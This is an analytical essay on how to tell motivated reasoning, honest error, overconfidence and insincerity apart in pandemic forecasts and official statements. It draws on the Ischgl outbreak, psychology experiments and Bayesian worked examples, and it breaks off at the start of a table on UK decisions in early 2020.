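# Telling motivated reasoning from honest error in expert and executive judgements about COVID-19

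## Biased, mistaken or insincere: what the question asks

In motivated reasoning, a person's wishes influence how they handle evidence, usually without their noticing, and pull them towards a conclusion they want. Its main rival as an explanation of false beliefs is honest error, a mistake made without that influence. The difference became a public matter during the COVID-19 pandemic, when scientists, officials and company heads had to judge a new disease within weeks, on poor data, and often with money, office or reputation at stake. Some forecasts were much too mild, and others were too grim. The philosophers Jefferson and Bortolotti recall in *On the Moral Psychology of the Pandemic Agent* that before the UK reopened in the summer of 2021, forecasters often spoke of 100,000 cases, but the summer peak was around 50,000.

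The dispute over Ischgl, a ski resort in the Austrian state of Tyrol, is typical. On 29 February 2020, more than a dozen air passengers who had just been on holiday in Ischgl tested positive for the virus on arriving in Iceland. Within a week, Iceland's chief epidemiologist was advising anyone back from the village to self-quarantine. Tyrol's chief medical officer said it was "very unlikely that the infections occurred in Tyrol" (Fortune, 2020). The skiing and parties went on for several more days. More than 6,000 people from 45 countries later said they had caught the virus on holiday there. Peter Kolba, who chairs an Austrian consumer association, claimed in DW's *Did Austrian authorities collude over coronavirus coverup?* that the warning came late "for commercial reasons". The authorities say they acted responsibly on what they knew at the time, according to the Qatar Tribune.

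Someone with a stake in the outbreak being mild said it would be mild, and was wrong. What explains the error, and how far should anyone trust that person's next judgement?

### Motivated reasoning and its rivals

*The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) gives the standard psychological account. People with an accuracy goal want the right conclusion, whatever it is, and use the methods that seem most appropriate, whereas people with a directional goal want a particular conclusion and use the memories, beliefs and rules most likely to yield it. A person can have both goals at once, and so can study a question hard and still be biased. In one experiment that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to go on a date with someone paid closer attention to that person than to others, and also liked the person better.

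Kunda proposed, however, that people try to build a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and that they draw the conclusion they want only if they can muster the evidence for it. When experimenters led a group of mostly extraverted students to think that introversion helps academic success, the students rated themselves as less extraverted than they otherwise would have, but still as extraverts. In a related experiment, people who had come to see introversion as desirable were quicker to recall their own introverted behaviour. They had searched their memories selectively without knowing it. People do not realise that with a different goal they might have justified the opposite view, which Kunda calls the "illusion of objectivity".

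A sincere manner and a respectable argument do not rule out motivated reasoning, which normally comes with both. Motives can influence judgement most when evidence is thin and ambiguous, as it was in February and early March 2020.

Whether a judgement was biased, mistaken or insincere matters because it affects how far to trust the next one. One example of honest error is the early underestimate of how fast COVID-19 spread. Early papers, mostly about China, put the doubling time of cases at five to seven days. *Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) later estimated about three days for European epidemics before strong restrictions. Anyone who trusted the early papers would have expected far too much time to prepare. The BBC reported that British government advisers admitted to the country's public inquiry that they had underestimated the speed of transmission,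 and it is hard to see what they stood to gain from the mistake. People who make honest errors like this deserve trust again once they have better data.

General overconfidence differs from motivated optimism in that the person is surer than the evidence warrants, whichever way the conclusion points. Jefferson and Bortolotti connect it with a need for closure, a wish to have some answer rather than a particular one. They suggest telling the two apart by how people treat new evidence. People who need closure tend to disregard all of it once they have settled on a view, whereas motivated optimists take in the good news and leave out the bad. The sensible correction for an overconfident forecaster is to lower the stated certainty, with no reason to shift the forecast itself up or down.

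Experiments also support carelessness as an explanation for error. In several studies that Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgements showed fewer of the standard biases, and people under time pressure showed more. Expecting to justify a judgement helped only if people knew they would have to before they saw the information. Someone who judged carelessly might do well on the next question, given time and a reason to take care.

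An insincere statement is a public claim that the speaker does not believe, or believes much less firmly than stated. The speaker's private judgement may be excellent, but listeners have no access to it. In March 2020 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, said that the next twelve weeks could "turn the tide of this disease" if people took the steps his government had set out. Jefferson and Bortolotti say it is hard to tell how far such statements reflected what Johnson believed, and they add that leaders who ask for sacrifices have a reason to sound certain.

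These explanations can also overlap. In a 1959 experiment that Kunda discusses, the psychologists Festinger and Carlsmith induced people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable. These people later rated the task 1.35 on a scale with a maximum of 5, while the usual rating was slightly negative. They had moved some way towards believing what they had said. Similarly, an official who starts reassuring the public for tactical reasons may come to believe those reassurances.

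In the Ischgl case, the Independent Commission of Experts appointed by the Tyrolean government concluded that the public information of 5 and 8 March 2020, which called contagion in Tyrol unlikely, was incorrect. It also concluded that there had been "serious misjudgements" in one district and that the officials had decided "without pressure from a third party". This is evidence against the explanation that hoteliers pressured the authorities, but officials could have wanted the ski season to continue without being pressured. The commission also had no mandate to examine fault.

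Other evidence suggests insincerity but doesn't establish it. The statement of 5 March suggested that the passengers had caught the virus on the plane, but Austria's Supreme Court found that when it was released, the authorities already had reason to believe that one man had fallen ill before the flight. The court still held that the state was not liable, partly because the wording was vague and provisional (DW, *Austria not liable for Ischgl ski resort COVID outbreak*, 2023). In an email described in an agency report carried by The Local (2020), a district official wrote of getting Ischgl "out of the line of fire". The agency took this as a sign that the authorities had misled the public, but an official who sincerely thought that the infections had happened elsewhere could have written the same words. Prosecutors dropped their investigation of five people in November 2021, saying they had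 no evidence of culpable conduct (DW, *No charges over Austria ski resort COVID outbreak*, 2021).

### Bias is about how, error is about whether

Bias concerns how a person came to hold a belief, and error concerns whether the belief is true. Much loose talk blurs this distinction by treating "biased" as a stronger word for "wrong". *Behavioural public health?* (Galizzi, 2022), for instance, lists "biased, distorted, or sub-optimal decisions" by pandemic experts together. In the book *Bias*, the philosopher Thomas Kelly describes bias as a systematic departure from a norm. A reviewer of the book objected that the norm cannot simply be truth, because people who long ago fitted their beliefs to the evidence and concluded that the sun circles the earth were wrong but not biased. On this view, the relevant norm is to fit one's beliefs to the evidence. Kelly also gives an example of a biased belief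 that is true, in which a thinker believes without any evidence that pit bulls are dangerous, in a world where they are.

The clearest pandemic examples of beliefs pulled by wishes come from groups, because a survey can compare people whose wishes differ. *Motivated Optimism and Workplace Risk* (Orhun, Cohn and Raymond, 2024) uses May 2020 survey answers from American employees who had no choice about going back to their workplaces. As their return date approached, employees grew more optimistic about the risk of infection at work and less optimistic about the risk at home, although a closer date does not make an office safer. The change was largest among those over 60 or with underlying illnesses, who had most to fear, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Workers returning to the office become more optimistic about COVID-19 safety* (2022). The lower row of the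 table gives a hypothetical example of one such employee in two different offices.

| | The belief is true | The belief is false |
|---|---|---|
| **No pull from wishes** | Iceland's chief epidemiologist infers from a cluster of cases that Ischgl is a source of infection. | A planner in February 2020 relies on the published doubling times of five to seven days. |
| **Pulled by wishes** | An employee who must return next week talks herself into thinking the office low-risk. It is nearly empty and well aired. | The same employee reasons in the same way. The office is crowded and the virus is spreading in it. |

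The employee's state of mind is the same in both lower cells. The Tyrolean officials belong in the right-hand column if they believed what they said, but their statements alone are not enough to tell which row they belong in. If they did not believe it, they do not belong in the table, which covers only beliefs.

Statisticians use the word in a narrower sense, and it is a useful one. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, give the definition: the bias of a method of estimation is the average of its estimates, over many samples, minus the true value. Suppose that 30% of a town has the disease and that many teams each test five people. A team that reports the share in its own sample will often be far out, since it can only report 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, but the average over all the teams comes to 30%. The method produces random error and no bias. Now let every team add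 one imaginary infected person and one imaginary healthy person to its sample before working out the share. The average report rises to about 36%, which is a bias, but the reports scatter less. The usual measure of inaccuracy is

mean squared error = bias² + variance,

and it comes to 0.042 for the plain method and 0.025 for the biased one. A biased method can be the more accurate of the two.

Hahn and Harris therefore argue that anyone alleging a harmful bias should show that estimates are off on average across a broad range of situations, and that the bias makes them less accurate. One wrong forecast about one virus cannot show this. They also doubt that wishful thinking is common. Decades of controlled experiments have produced little evidence that wanting an outcome directly raises the probability people give it, and some studies found that people rate bad outcomes as more likely. When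 wishful forecasts do appear outside the laboratory, Hahn and Harris think people have usually reached them by fairly interpreting one-sided evidence.

This contradicts Kunda less than it seems to, because Kunda argued that motivation largely affects which evidence people call to mind. But it does give assessors a reason not to assume that anyone with a stake must have distorted the evidence. Disagreement alone doesn't prove bias either, because people who start from different prior probabilities can interpret the same evidence without bias and still reach different conclusions.

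### Beliefs about risk and judgements of value

Some disputes that seemed to be about the virus were about which harms to tolerate. Jefferson and Bortolotti point out that governments had to estimate what would happen under each policy and also weigh goods such as health and schooling against each other. Only the estimates can be true or false in the way a forecast is.

Decision theory separates how likely an official thinks an outbreak is from how bad they think each mistake would be. Suppose an official counts closing a resort unnecessarily as a loss of 1 unit, and leaving it open in an outbreak as a loss of 9. Closing then has the lower expected loss whenever the chance of an outbreak exceeds 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. An official who counts the two losses as equal should wait until the chance passes 50%. If both put the chance at 30%, the first closes the resort and the second keeps it open,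 though neither has misread any evidence. A late closure is therefore weak evidence that an official was too optimistic about the risk.

In practice people often mix value judgements with beliefs about risk. It is unpleasant to argue that a certain number of deaths is acceptable to keep businesses open, and much easier to argue that there will be few deaths. Jefferson and Bortolotti note that a person who thinks the risks are overstated can deny that any trade-off between liberty and health is necessary. Someone who favours strict measures and would rather not discuss their drawbacks faces the same temptation. In this way a value judgement can supply the directional goal for a belief about risk.

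### The epidemic quantities

Almost every forecast of how bad the epidemic would be involves four quantities, and forecasters could make honest or convenient mistakes about each.

Doubling time is the number of days cases take to double. Over 30 days, an epidemic that doubles every six days grows 32-fold, while one that doubles every three days grows about 1,000-fold. Pellis and colleagues also found that restrictions usually took at least nine days to show an effect in the data. At the European pace of one doubling every three days, cases grow eightfold in that time.

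Reported cases are the infections that testing has found, and in early 2020 they were a small part of the total. The modelling study *Dynamics of COVID-19 under social distancing measures are driven by transmission network* starts from conditions meant to resemble large American cities when they issued stay-at-home orders, with about 200 reported cases and 5 deaths per million people and roughly 1% of the population already infected. That is 10,000 infections per million, or 50 for every reported case.

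The infection fatality rate is the share of all infected people, detected or not, who die of the infection. It is easy to confuse with deaths per reported case. *Early Insights from Statistical and Mathematical Modeling of Key Epidemiologic Parameters* gives worldwide totals of 101,927 reported cases and 3,486 deaths by 7 March 2020, so deaths were 3.4% of reported cases. In the model city, deaths are 2.5% of reported cases but only 0.05% of infections.

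That 0.05% is too low because of the delay between infection and death. In the same model, the number of critically ill people keeps rising for about 15 days even if transmission stops completely. If infections have been doubling every three days, today's total is 32 times that of 15 days ago, and the people now dying belong mostly to the earlier, smaller group. Dividing the deaths by that group gives about 1.6%. So anyone looking for a figure can find ones ranging from 0.05% to 2.5% for the same city on the same day.

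Researchers later got firmer estimates of the infection fatality rate from antibody surveys, which show how many people have had the infection, including those who never took a test. *Variation in the COVID-19 infection–fatality ratio by age, time, and geography* (2022) matches such surveys with total deaths. But the rate varied so much that no one can call a claim about it wrong without knowing which place, population and date it refers to. Ioannidis (2020), in *Infection fatality rate of COVID-19 inferred from seroprevalence data*, found a median of 0.27% across 51 locations, with a range of 0.00% to 1.63%. For New York City in the spring of 2020, Rickards and Kilpatrick (2023), in *Age-specific SARS-CoV-2 infection fatality rates*, estimated 0.06% for people aged 18 to 45 and 4.7% for those over 75. In England, the rate fell by more than 90% in every age group between early 2021 and February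 2023, according to *The real-time infection hospitalisation and fatality risk across the COVID-19 pandemic*.

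## Why a wrong belief alone does not show bias

With figures as scattered as these, people could badly misjudge the danger without any help from their wishes. To say what a wish would add, an assessor first needs an account of how an unbiased person changes their mind. Most researchers take theirs from Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability that is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 50% is odds of 1 to 1. The rule is

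odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

A person's prior is the probability they gave the claim before seeing the evidence, expressed here as odds. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence by how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Hahn and Harris defend Bayes' rule as a standard because people who update in some other way need more data, on average, to become equally accurate.

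The economist Thaler (2022), in *The Fake News Effect*, adds a term for what the person would like to be true. Logarithms turn the multiplication into a sum, and for the claim that an epidemic will be severe the model becomes

log odds after = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio + φ × pull of the wish.

The pull is positive if the person would like the claim to be true and negative if they would like it to be false. The parameter φ is the person's susceptibility to this pull, and when φ is zero the formula reduces to Bayes' rule. A motivated reasoner in this model still has a prior and responds to evidence, but acts as if they had received one more piece of evidence for the side they favour.

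### Two advisers with the same answer

Suppose the available evidence is four times as likely if a severe epidemic is coming as if it is not, and a minister asks two advisers how likely a severe epidemic is. Adviser A has no stake in the answer and started at 10%, perhaps because most earlier alarms about new viruses had not been followed by severe epidemics. The evidence raises A's odds from 1:9 to 4:9, a probability of 31%. Adviser B started at 50% and should reach odds of 4:1, or 80%. But B badly wants the epidemic to be mild, and this wish lowers B's odds by a factor of nine to 4:9, which is also 31%.

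Both advisers tell the minister that there is a 31% chance of a severe epidemic. Waiting for the outcome won't show which adviser is biased, because their forecasts will be equally accurate whether the epidemic is severe or mild. A biased adviser is just as likely to give this forecast as an unbiased one, so its likelihood ratio is 1. By Bayes' rule, a minister who gave even odds that an adviser was biased should still give even odds after hearing it.

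To tell the advisers apart, the minister has to observe something besides the forecast and the outcome.

| Further observation | Adviser A | Adviser B |
|---|---|---|
| A forecast on record from before the evidence arrived | 10% | 50% |
| A fresh look at the same evidence after the stake has gone | 31% | 80% |
| A second, independent piece of evidence, also 4 to 1 for a severe epidemic, if B's wish acts on each piece | 64% | 16% |
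| The same second piece, if B's wish acted only once | 64% | 64% |

An old forecast is the simplest of these to use. It shows that A rose from 10% and B fell from 50%, when the evidence should have raised both.

Whether more evidence helps to tell A and B apart depends on which part of B's reasoning the wish affects. In Thaler's model, it affects how B interprets new information, so B drifts further from A with each report. Thaler mentions a similar model by the economist Guy Mayraz in which the wish affects the prior instead. If B's wish had only lowered the starting point from 50% to 10%, B would treat every later report exactly as A does, and watching how they respond to those reports would not reveal the difference.

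### Observational equivalence

When two explanations predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour does not show which explanation is correct. Researchers call this observational equivalence. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that it affects most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change. They imagine a sceptic who reads a scientific report on global warming and a news article calling warming a hoax, and who believes the article. The sceptic may be judging both texts in a way that protects an existing view, or may want the right answer and trust that news outlet more than scientists. The resulting belief is the same, but changing it would take a different motive in the first case and a source the sceptic finds credible in the second.

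The same ambiguity arises when an official dismisses a warning about a virus, if the forecasters who issued it were far too gloomy in an earlier outbreak. Such distrust can even weaken the test of the old forecast. Druckman and McGrath point out that people may honestly move away from a message if they think the speaker knows the facts but has interests opposed to theirs. Strong suspicion of whoever supplied the evidence could then explain B's fall from 50% to 31% without any wishful thinking. An assessor would have to ask B about the source and check whether B distrusted it before it provided any unwelcome evidence.

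People also under-react to evidence when they have nothing at stake. In experiments from the 1960s that Hahn and Harris review, participants saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and judged which of two bags they came from. The participants had little reason to prefer either bag, yet their judgements moved less than Bayes' rule required, though in the right direction. So an adviser who moves from 50% to only 65% when the evidence warrants 80% is doing what many people would do with no stake in the answer.

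Bias is harder still to isolate because people tend to want their existing beliefs to be true. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025), a review of the field, describes this problem. For a political partisan, welcome news usually fits both prior beliefs and desires, and unwelcome news conflicts with both, so a partisan who believes only the welcome news could be responding to either. The same is largely true of people whose work is affected by epidemics. A specialist who has spent a career warning about pandemics expects the next virus to be dangerous, and their reputation would benefit if it were. A hotelier who has traded through twenty flu seasons expects the next one to be mild, and would lose money if it were not. If each accepts the study that suits them, their experience alone might explain it.

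Several popular ways of showing bias fail for this reason. The legal scholar Kahan, in *Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm*, says that keeping an opinion after reading contrary evidence does not prove bias. People may have given the evidence its full weight but started with a prior strong enough to keep them on the same side. They may also have met the same arguments before, in which case repetition should not move them. Kahan prefers an experiment that keeps the evidence fixed and changes only which political side it seems to help. In one such study, participants took a short reasoning test. Some then read that people who accept climate change score higher on it, while others read the reverse. Partisans thought the test more valid when their own side did well.

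Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Bayesian or biased*, object that this switch changes two things at once. News that one's opponents reason better is unwelcome, but it may also conflict with what one has seen and read about them. Their own design comes closer to what the minister would need. In the first of two studies, 501 American adults rated the probability that each of 16 political statements was true. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two times in three, and they later rated the statements again. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so someone who began at 40% and saw TRUE should end at 57%. If people consistently changed their ratings less than this ratio implies after unwelcome signals, or more after welcome ones, that would indicate political bias.

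Tappin and colleagues used the design to test a popular idea that matters for judging experts, that clever people are more biased because they are better at arguing themselves into things. They found little evidence for it, and people who did better on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to the Bayesian answer. Outside a laboratory, though, there is almost never an agreed measure of how strong the evidence is, and people seldom write down their priors.

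### Thaler's experiment

Thaler found a way to use messages that carry no evidence. If a message has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, meaning it is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, an unbiased person will not react to it whatever their prior. Any consistent reaction must come from something other than the evidence.

In June 2018 Thaler recruited 1,387 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Of these, 1,300 finished and 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks. They answered numerical questions on nine politically charged topics, such as crime, climate change and gun laws, as well as on three neutral topics and their own performance. One question gave the rate of murder and manslaughter in 2008, 54 per million Americans, and asked for the rate in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. The correct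 answer was 53. Participants had to give their median estimate, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low.

Participants then read a message saying that the true answer was greater than their guess, or that it was less. The message came either from True News, which was always right, or from Fake News, which was always wrong. Participants did not know which, and had to state the probability that it was True News. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of a $10 bonus.

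A participant who has honestly given a median should learn nothing about the source from the message. Suppose the message is "greater". True News sends it if the answer is above the guess, and Fake News sends it if the answer is below. The participant considers each of these 50% likely, so the message is equally probable from both sources, and the participant should trust "greater" and "less" equally. So should people who under-react to evidence or cling to their priors, because the message contains no evidence about the source.

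On the political topics, participants thought a message was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be True News when it suited their preferred party than when it did not, with a standard error of 0.6 points. The gap appeared on eight of the nine topics and was wider among stronger partisans. Participants trusted political messages that suited their party about 4 points more than messages on neutral topics, and trusted those that did not about 5 points less. They also gave more credence to messages saying that they had performed well.

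The effect is modest when expressed as odds. The average rating was about 57%, so a gap of 9 points is roughly the difference between 62% and 53%. The wish therefore multiplies or divides the odds by about 1.2, depending on whether the message is welcome. Adviser B's wish divided B's odds by 9. A wish of the size that Thaler measured would have lowered B's estimate from 80% only to about 77%. Officials and company heads may have far more at stake than partisans answering quiz questions, but the experiment did not measure how much stronger their wishes would be.

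Thaler tested several other explanations. Half the sample could guess again after seeing a message, and they were more likely to follow one that suited their party. If they had only been cheering for their side, they would have done so in their first guess and had no reason to change it. Some people may have misunderstood what a median is, but the result also held for those whose guess lay exactly midway between their own upper and lower bounds. It is harder to exclude the possibility that first guesses were hasty and less partisan than people's real views, and that the message prompted more thought. Thaler found no sign that people thought longer about welcome messages, on which they spent an average of 14.6 seconds, against 14.8 for unwelcome ones. A preregistered replication a year later, with new participants, confirmed the main results.

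This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists and is not just the result of differing priors. It is much less useful for showing that a particular person is biased. The 9 points are an average over hundreds of people, mostly Democrats and none chosen for expertise. The design also cannot separate how strongly people wish something were true from how easily their wishes sway them. It requires a message that carries no information, whereas the messages epidemiologists were sending to governments in March 2020 did carry information. Thaler adds that real information limits the distortion, so the beliefs of motivated reasoners who received precise evidence would move closer together.

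### When several models fit the same facts

Early in an epidemic, people disagree about both what the evidence means and how strong it is. The same number of deaths could come from a small outbreak of a very deadly virus or a large outbreak of a milder one. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (Qiao, September 2026) examines how wishes affect beliefs in such cases.

The 193 students in the experiment saw two carts, each holding two urns, labelled X and Y, with different mixtures of purple and orange balls. The computer picked an urn and showed one ball from it, and the students stated the probability that the urn was an X. Purple balls made up 70% of urn X and 25% of urn Y in the first cart, and 35% and 85% in the second. In one version of the task, X and Y were equally likely to be picked, so a purple ball meant a 74% chance of X if it came from the first cart and a 29% chance if it came from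 the second.

Bayes' rule requires a weighted average over the two carts, which comes to 49%. But some people pick whichever cart makes a purple ball more likely, here the second, and reason as if it were the only one, so they answer 29%. Qiao classified 132 students as Bayesian and 33 as "best-fit" reasoners of this kind, based on their answers when both urns paid the same. The other 28 mostly stayed at their priors.

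In another block of the experiment, students earned an extra 20 tokens, or about 13 cents, whenever the urn was an X. This raised the probability they gave to X by 1.7 percentage points overall, by 8.4 points among the best-fit reasoners, and by 0.5 points among the Bayesians, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Qiao's explanation is that a small wish can make a best-fit reasoner switch from one cart to the other, which changes the answer sharply, while someone who averages over both carts shifts only slightly. If so, the effect should be larger when the two carts fit the ball almost equally well. It was, but the difference was not statistically significant. The size of the best-fit group is also uncertain. When Qiao allowed the groups to differ in how error-prone they were, the best-fit group grew to 63 students and the effect in it fell to 4.9 points.

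A forecaster who commits to one account of the data without considering another is more open to wishful thinking. Yet people who reasoned only from the best-fitting account said 29% when the right answer was 49%, even though they had no reason to prefer either urn. Confident, lopsided forecasts can come from a habit of choosing a single model, so they are not by themselves a sign of motive.

Qiao describes the wish as changing how a person reads the evidence, but notes that putting the same distortion into the prior gives exactly the same final belief. A single forecast from either adviser therefore cannot show whether the distortion was in the reading of the evidence or in the prior.

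### May surprising evidence get a harder look?

So far we have treated the weight of the evidence as a fixed number that an unbiased person estimates correctly. Philosophers and psychologists disagree about whether this is the right standard. The practical question is whether an expert who expected a mild epidemic was entitled to examine alarming studies more closely than reassuring ones.

Some scholars argue that it can be reasonable to examine arguments against one's view more critically than arguments for it. Hutmacher and colleagues cite the philosopher Thomas Kelly (2008) among those who defend this position. If people have good grounds for their view, arguments against it are more likely to contain mistakes, so it makes sense to look for mistakes there. Hahn and Harris add that most evidence reaches us through other people, and a surprising report is a reason to reconsider how reliable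 the person who made it is.

Suppose a modeller reports that the epidemic will be severe. Everyone agrees beforehand that there is an 80% chance the modeller is competent and the report is correct, and a 20% chance the report is no better than a coin toss. An adviser who had put the chance of a severe epidemic at 10% should now raise it to 50%, and lower the chance that the modeller is competent from 80% to 44%. An adviser who started at 90% should go up to 99%, and raise the chance that the modeller is competent to 88%. Both updates follow Bayes' rule exactly. If the same modeller then reports on an unrelated question, the second adviser should multiply the odds of the reported answer by about 15, and the first by less than 3.

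To an outsider, this looks like favouritism, because each adviser trusts the expert who agrees with them. Hahn and Harris concede that the process can go badly wrong. They describe a simulation by the philosopher Erik Olsson in which Bayesian agents learned from the world and from one another, and adjusted their trust as they went. Some came to believe something false and distrust everyone who disagreed, but most converged on the truth, so the process can still be accurate on average.

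Kahan disagrees. Bayes' rule specifies how to update a belief using a likelihood ratio, but not how to determine that ratio. He argues that people who want accurate beliefs should determine it by criteria that do not depend on their prior. Someone who judged evidence only by whether it fitted their existing view would never change their mind, and someone who did so in part would learn more slowly than necessary. By this standard, an expert should grade a study's methods as if its conclusion were hidden. For this reason, some experiments conceal a study's result or a treatment's name from the people who judge it.

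The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. Kahan's complaint is strongest against people who count their prior twice, first to dismiss the evidence and then again when they combine it with what they already thought. The adviser who started at 10% did not do this, and moved to 50% despite losing a good deal of confidence in the modeller. An expert can doubt a surprising source and still learn from it, but one who uses such doubts as a reason not to change their estimate at all needs some further justification. Harsh criticism of evidence also does not show that a person has refused to learn from it. Tappin and colleagues recall a 1987 study by Kunda in which women who drank a lot of coffee were more critical than other people of research linking coffee to a disease, yet substantially raised their estimates of their own risk.

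Neither side holds that people may weigh evidence according to their wishes. An assessor should therefore look for cases in which the unwelcome evidence is not also the surprising evidence. If an official wants a mild epidemic but has said in private that a severe one is likely, an alarming study is unwelcome but not surprising, and Kelly's argument does not justify scrutinising it especially hard. A reassuring study would deserve more scrutiny because it would be surprising. If the official both wanted and expected a mild epidemic, tough questions about an alarming study could come from either disappointment or surprise.

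### When the prior is itself a product of desire

The accuser could reply that adviser A's low prior had the same effect as B's wish, and that nobody has asked where the prior came from. If A had reached 10% years earlier by wishfully dismissing a series of warnings, A's judgement today would still reflect that earlier bias. Hutmacher and colleagues argue that weighing new evidence against old is sound only if one acquired the old evidence soundly, and that people choose which sources to trust rather than absorbing information passively.

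Thaler's data give the reply some support. If people's errors come partly from earlier motivated reasoning, the direction of a person's error should be some evidence of what they want to believe. Someone who guessed too high would tend to want a high answer, and would put too much trust in a message saying that the answer was higher still. Thaler found this pattern on the political questions, where people considered the false messages, which pushed them further from the truth, 6 percentage points more likely to be True News than the true ones, but not on neutral questions. The difference in how much people trusted messages favouring each party also accounted for 13% of the variation in their initial beliefs, while age, sex, race, income, education, religion and home state together accounted for 7%.

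So desire probably does shape some priors. But at 13%, most of the variation remains unexplained, and a correlation does not show whether the desire or the belief came first. Hutmacher and colleagues note that people may want something to be true because they already believe it. An investor who sincerely expects a mild epidemic may buy airline shares in February, and then has a financial interest in being right. Someone who looked only at the portfolio in March would conclude that the investment had produced the belief.

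Accepting the reply without evidence would also mean finding bias in every interested person who started with a low estimate, including those who had good reasons and those who turned out to be right. No record of careful reasoning could clear them, since an assessor could always move the wish back to an earlier date. The reply is more reasonable as a hypothesis about a particular person, because it then has consequences that one can check. A prior that came from experience should resemble the priors of people with similar experience and no stake. It should also be older than the stake, and experiments that vary when people learn of an incentive show how much that order can matter. If A was already saying 10% before A had anything to gain from a mild epidemic, that particular gain cannot explain the number.

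## Reconstructing what could be known at the time

A forecast that looked absurd by June 2020 may have been a reasonable conclusion from the evidence available by February. Before accusing someone of bias, an assessor should therefore work out what an unbiased person in the same position could have concluded.

The assessor starts with the exact words of the claim and the date the person made it. "This virus will probably not reach us" and "we are ready if it does" are both optimistic, but they depend on different evidence, so one can be reasonable when the other is not. The assessor then lists the evidence that existed by that date and records which items reached the person, and how. A briefing addressed to a minister counts for more than a journal article the minister had no reason to read.

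The next step is to estimate the range of conclusions that a disinterested reader could have drawn from the list. The best guide is what such readers wrote at the time. The range is often wide, because experts with no stake also made large forecasting errors. A belief inside the range is not by itself evidence of bias, but it does not clear the person, since an unbiased adviser could also have reached adviser B's 31%. A belief well outside the range needs explaining, though missing information or carelessness might explain it as well as wishful thinking would.

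### Evidence that a person did not use

Evidence can fail to influence someone for several reasons, and they differ greatly in what they suggest about motive.

| What happened to the evidence | Where an assessor can look | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| It did not exist yet. | Dates of collection and publication | Nothing about bias |
| It existed, but the person did not see it. | Distribution lists, minutes, diaries | Honest error, or a fault in how the organisation passed information on |
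| The person saw it and gave it little weight. | Replies, notes, reasons given at the time | Bias only if the same reasons would not have sunk a welcome study |
| The person could have had it and chose not to. | Declined briefings, unanswered offers, cancelled surveys | Possibly a motive, if looking would have been cheap |

Deliberate avoidance can be a sign of motive because someone who only wants the right answer has no reason to turn down free and relevant information. Take again the ski-resort official who puts the chance of an outbreak at 30% and counts a needless closure as a loss of 1 and a missed outbreak as a loss of 9. Closing at once has an expected loss of 0.7. Now suppose that a laboratory offers to test a sample of bar staff overnight. The tests would reveal an outbreak 90% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If the official closes the resort only after a positive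 result, the expected loss is

0.3 × 0.1 × 9 + 0.7 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.34,

or about half what it was. An official who declines the offer must have some other reason. It may be a good one, for example that the laboratory is busy with hospital patients. But the official may also suspect what the tests would show and prefer not to find out.

Even then, avoidance does not distinguish motivated reasoning from insincerity, because some people leave a report unopened to protect a comfortable belief and others do it so that they can later say they never knew. One unread report is also weak evidence of avoidance when the person is busy. A pattern is stronger evidence. If a minister has an even chance of reading each paper, regardless of its content, the chance of reading all five reassuring ones and none of the five alarming ones is about 1 in 1,000.

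### Knowing how it ended

Assessors are hampered by knowing what happened next, which the people they are judging did not know. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff measured the effect of such knowledge in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). Participants read a short account of the war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The war could have ended in a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. One group read no ending, while each of the others read that a particular outcome had occurred. All participants then judged from the account how likely each outcome had been.

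People who read no ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34%, on average, while those who read that the British won gave it 57%. False endings also raised estimates. People who read that the Gurkhas won gave that outcome 38%, compared with 21% among those who read no ending. Participants also rated the facts that fitted their ending as more relevant. In a later experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and they still gave the reported outcome too high a probability. This effect, called hindsight bias, persists even when people sincerely try to ignore the outcome.

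Outcome bias is a separate problem, because it can occur even when the assessor knows exactly what the odds were. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), the psychologists Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five studies in which students judged other people's decisions. In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with heart pain. The operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. On these figures, the operation raises the average age at death to 68.8, whether or not this patient survives. Yet the students rated such decisions as better thought out when they read that the outcome was good than when they read that it was bad. Most of those Baron and Hershey asked agreed that the outcome should not count.

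A dated evidence list helps against hindsight bias because it replaces the assessor's sense of what was obvious with documents, and excludes any written after the claim. It helps against outcome bias because it leaves out the result of the decision. An assessor can also ask whether the same list would look damning if the epidemic had died out early.

The list gives incomplete protection because somebody has to choose what goes on it, usually after the event. Fischhoff's participants found facts that fitted the ending more relevant, and whoever compiles the list may likewise pick out the warnings that came true and forget those that did not. Choosing the sources before reading them and deliberately searching for reassuring evidence both reduce this risk.

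### The UK governments, January to March 2020

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by the retired judge Baroness Hallett, published a report in November 2025 (amended in February 2026) on decision-making by the governments of the UK, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report*, her statement on publication. If she is right, ministers believed something in February that the evidence did not support, and a dated list should show what that belief was.

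In the list below, the WHO dates and first British cases come from a chronology reproduced by Lowry (2021), and the items on spread without symptoms come from The Herald. The January forecast comes from a scientist's account among the documents of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023). The scientist gave that account after the event, so the original January messages would be better evidence.

| Date in 2020 | Evidence | Who had it |
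|---|---|---|
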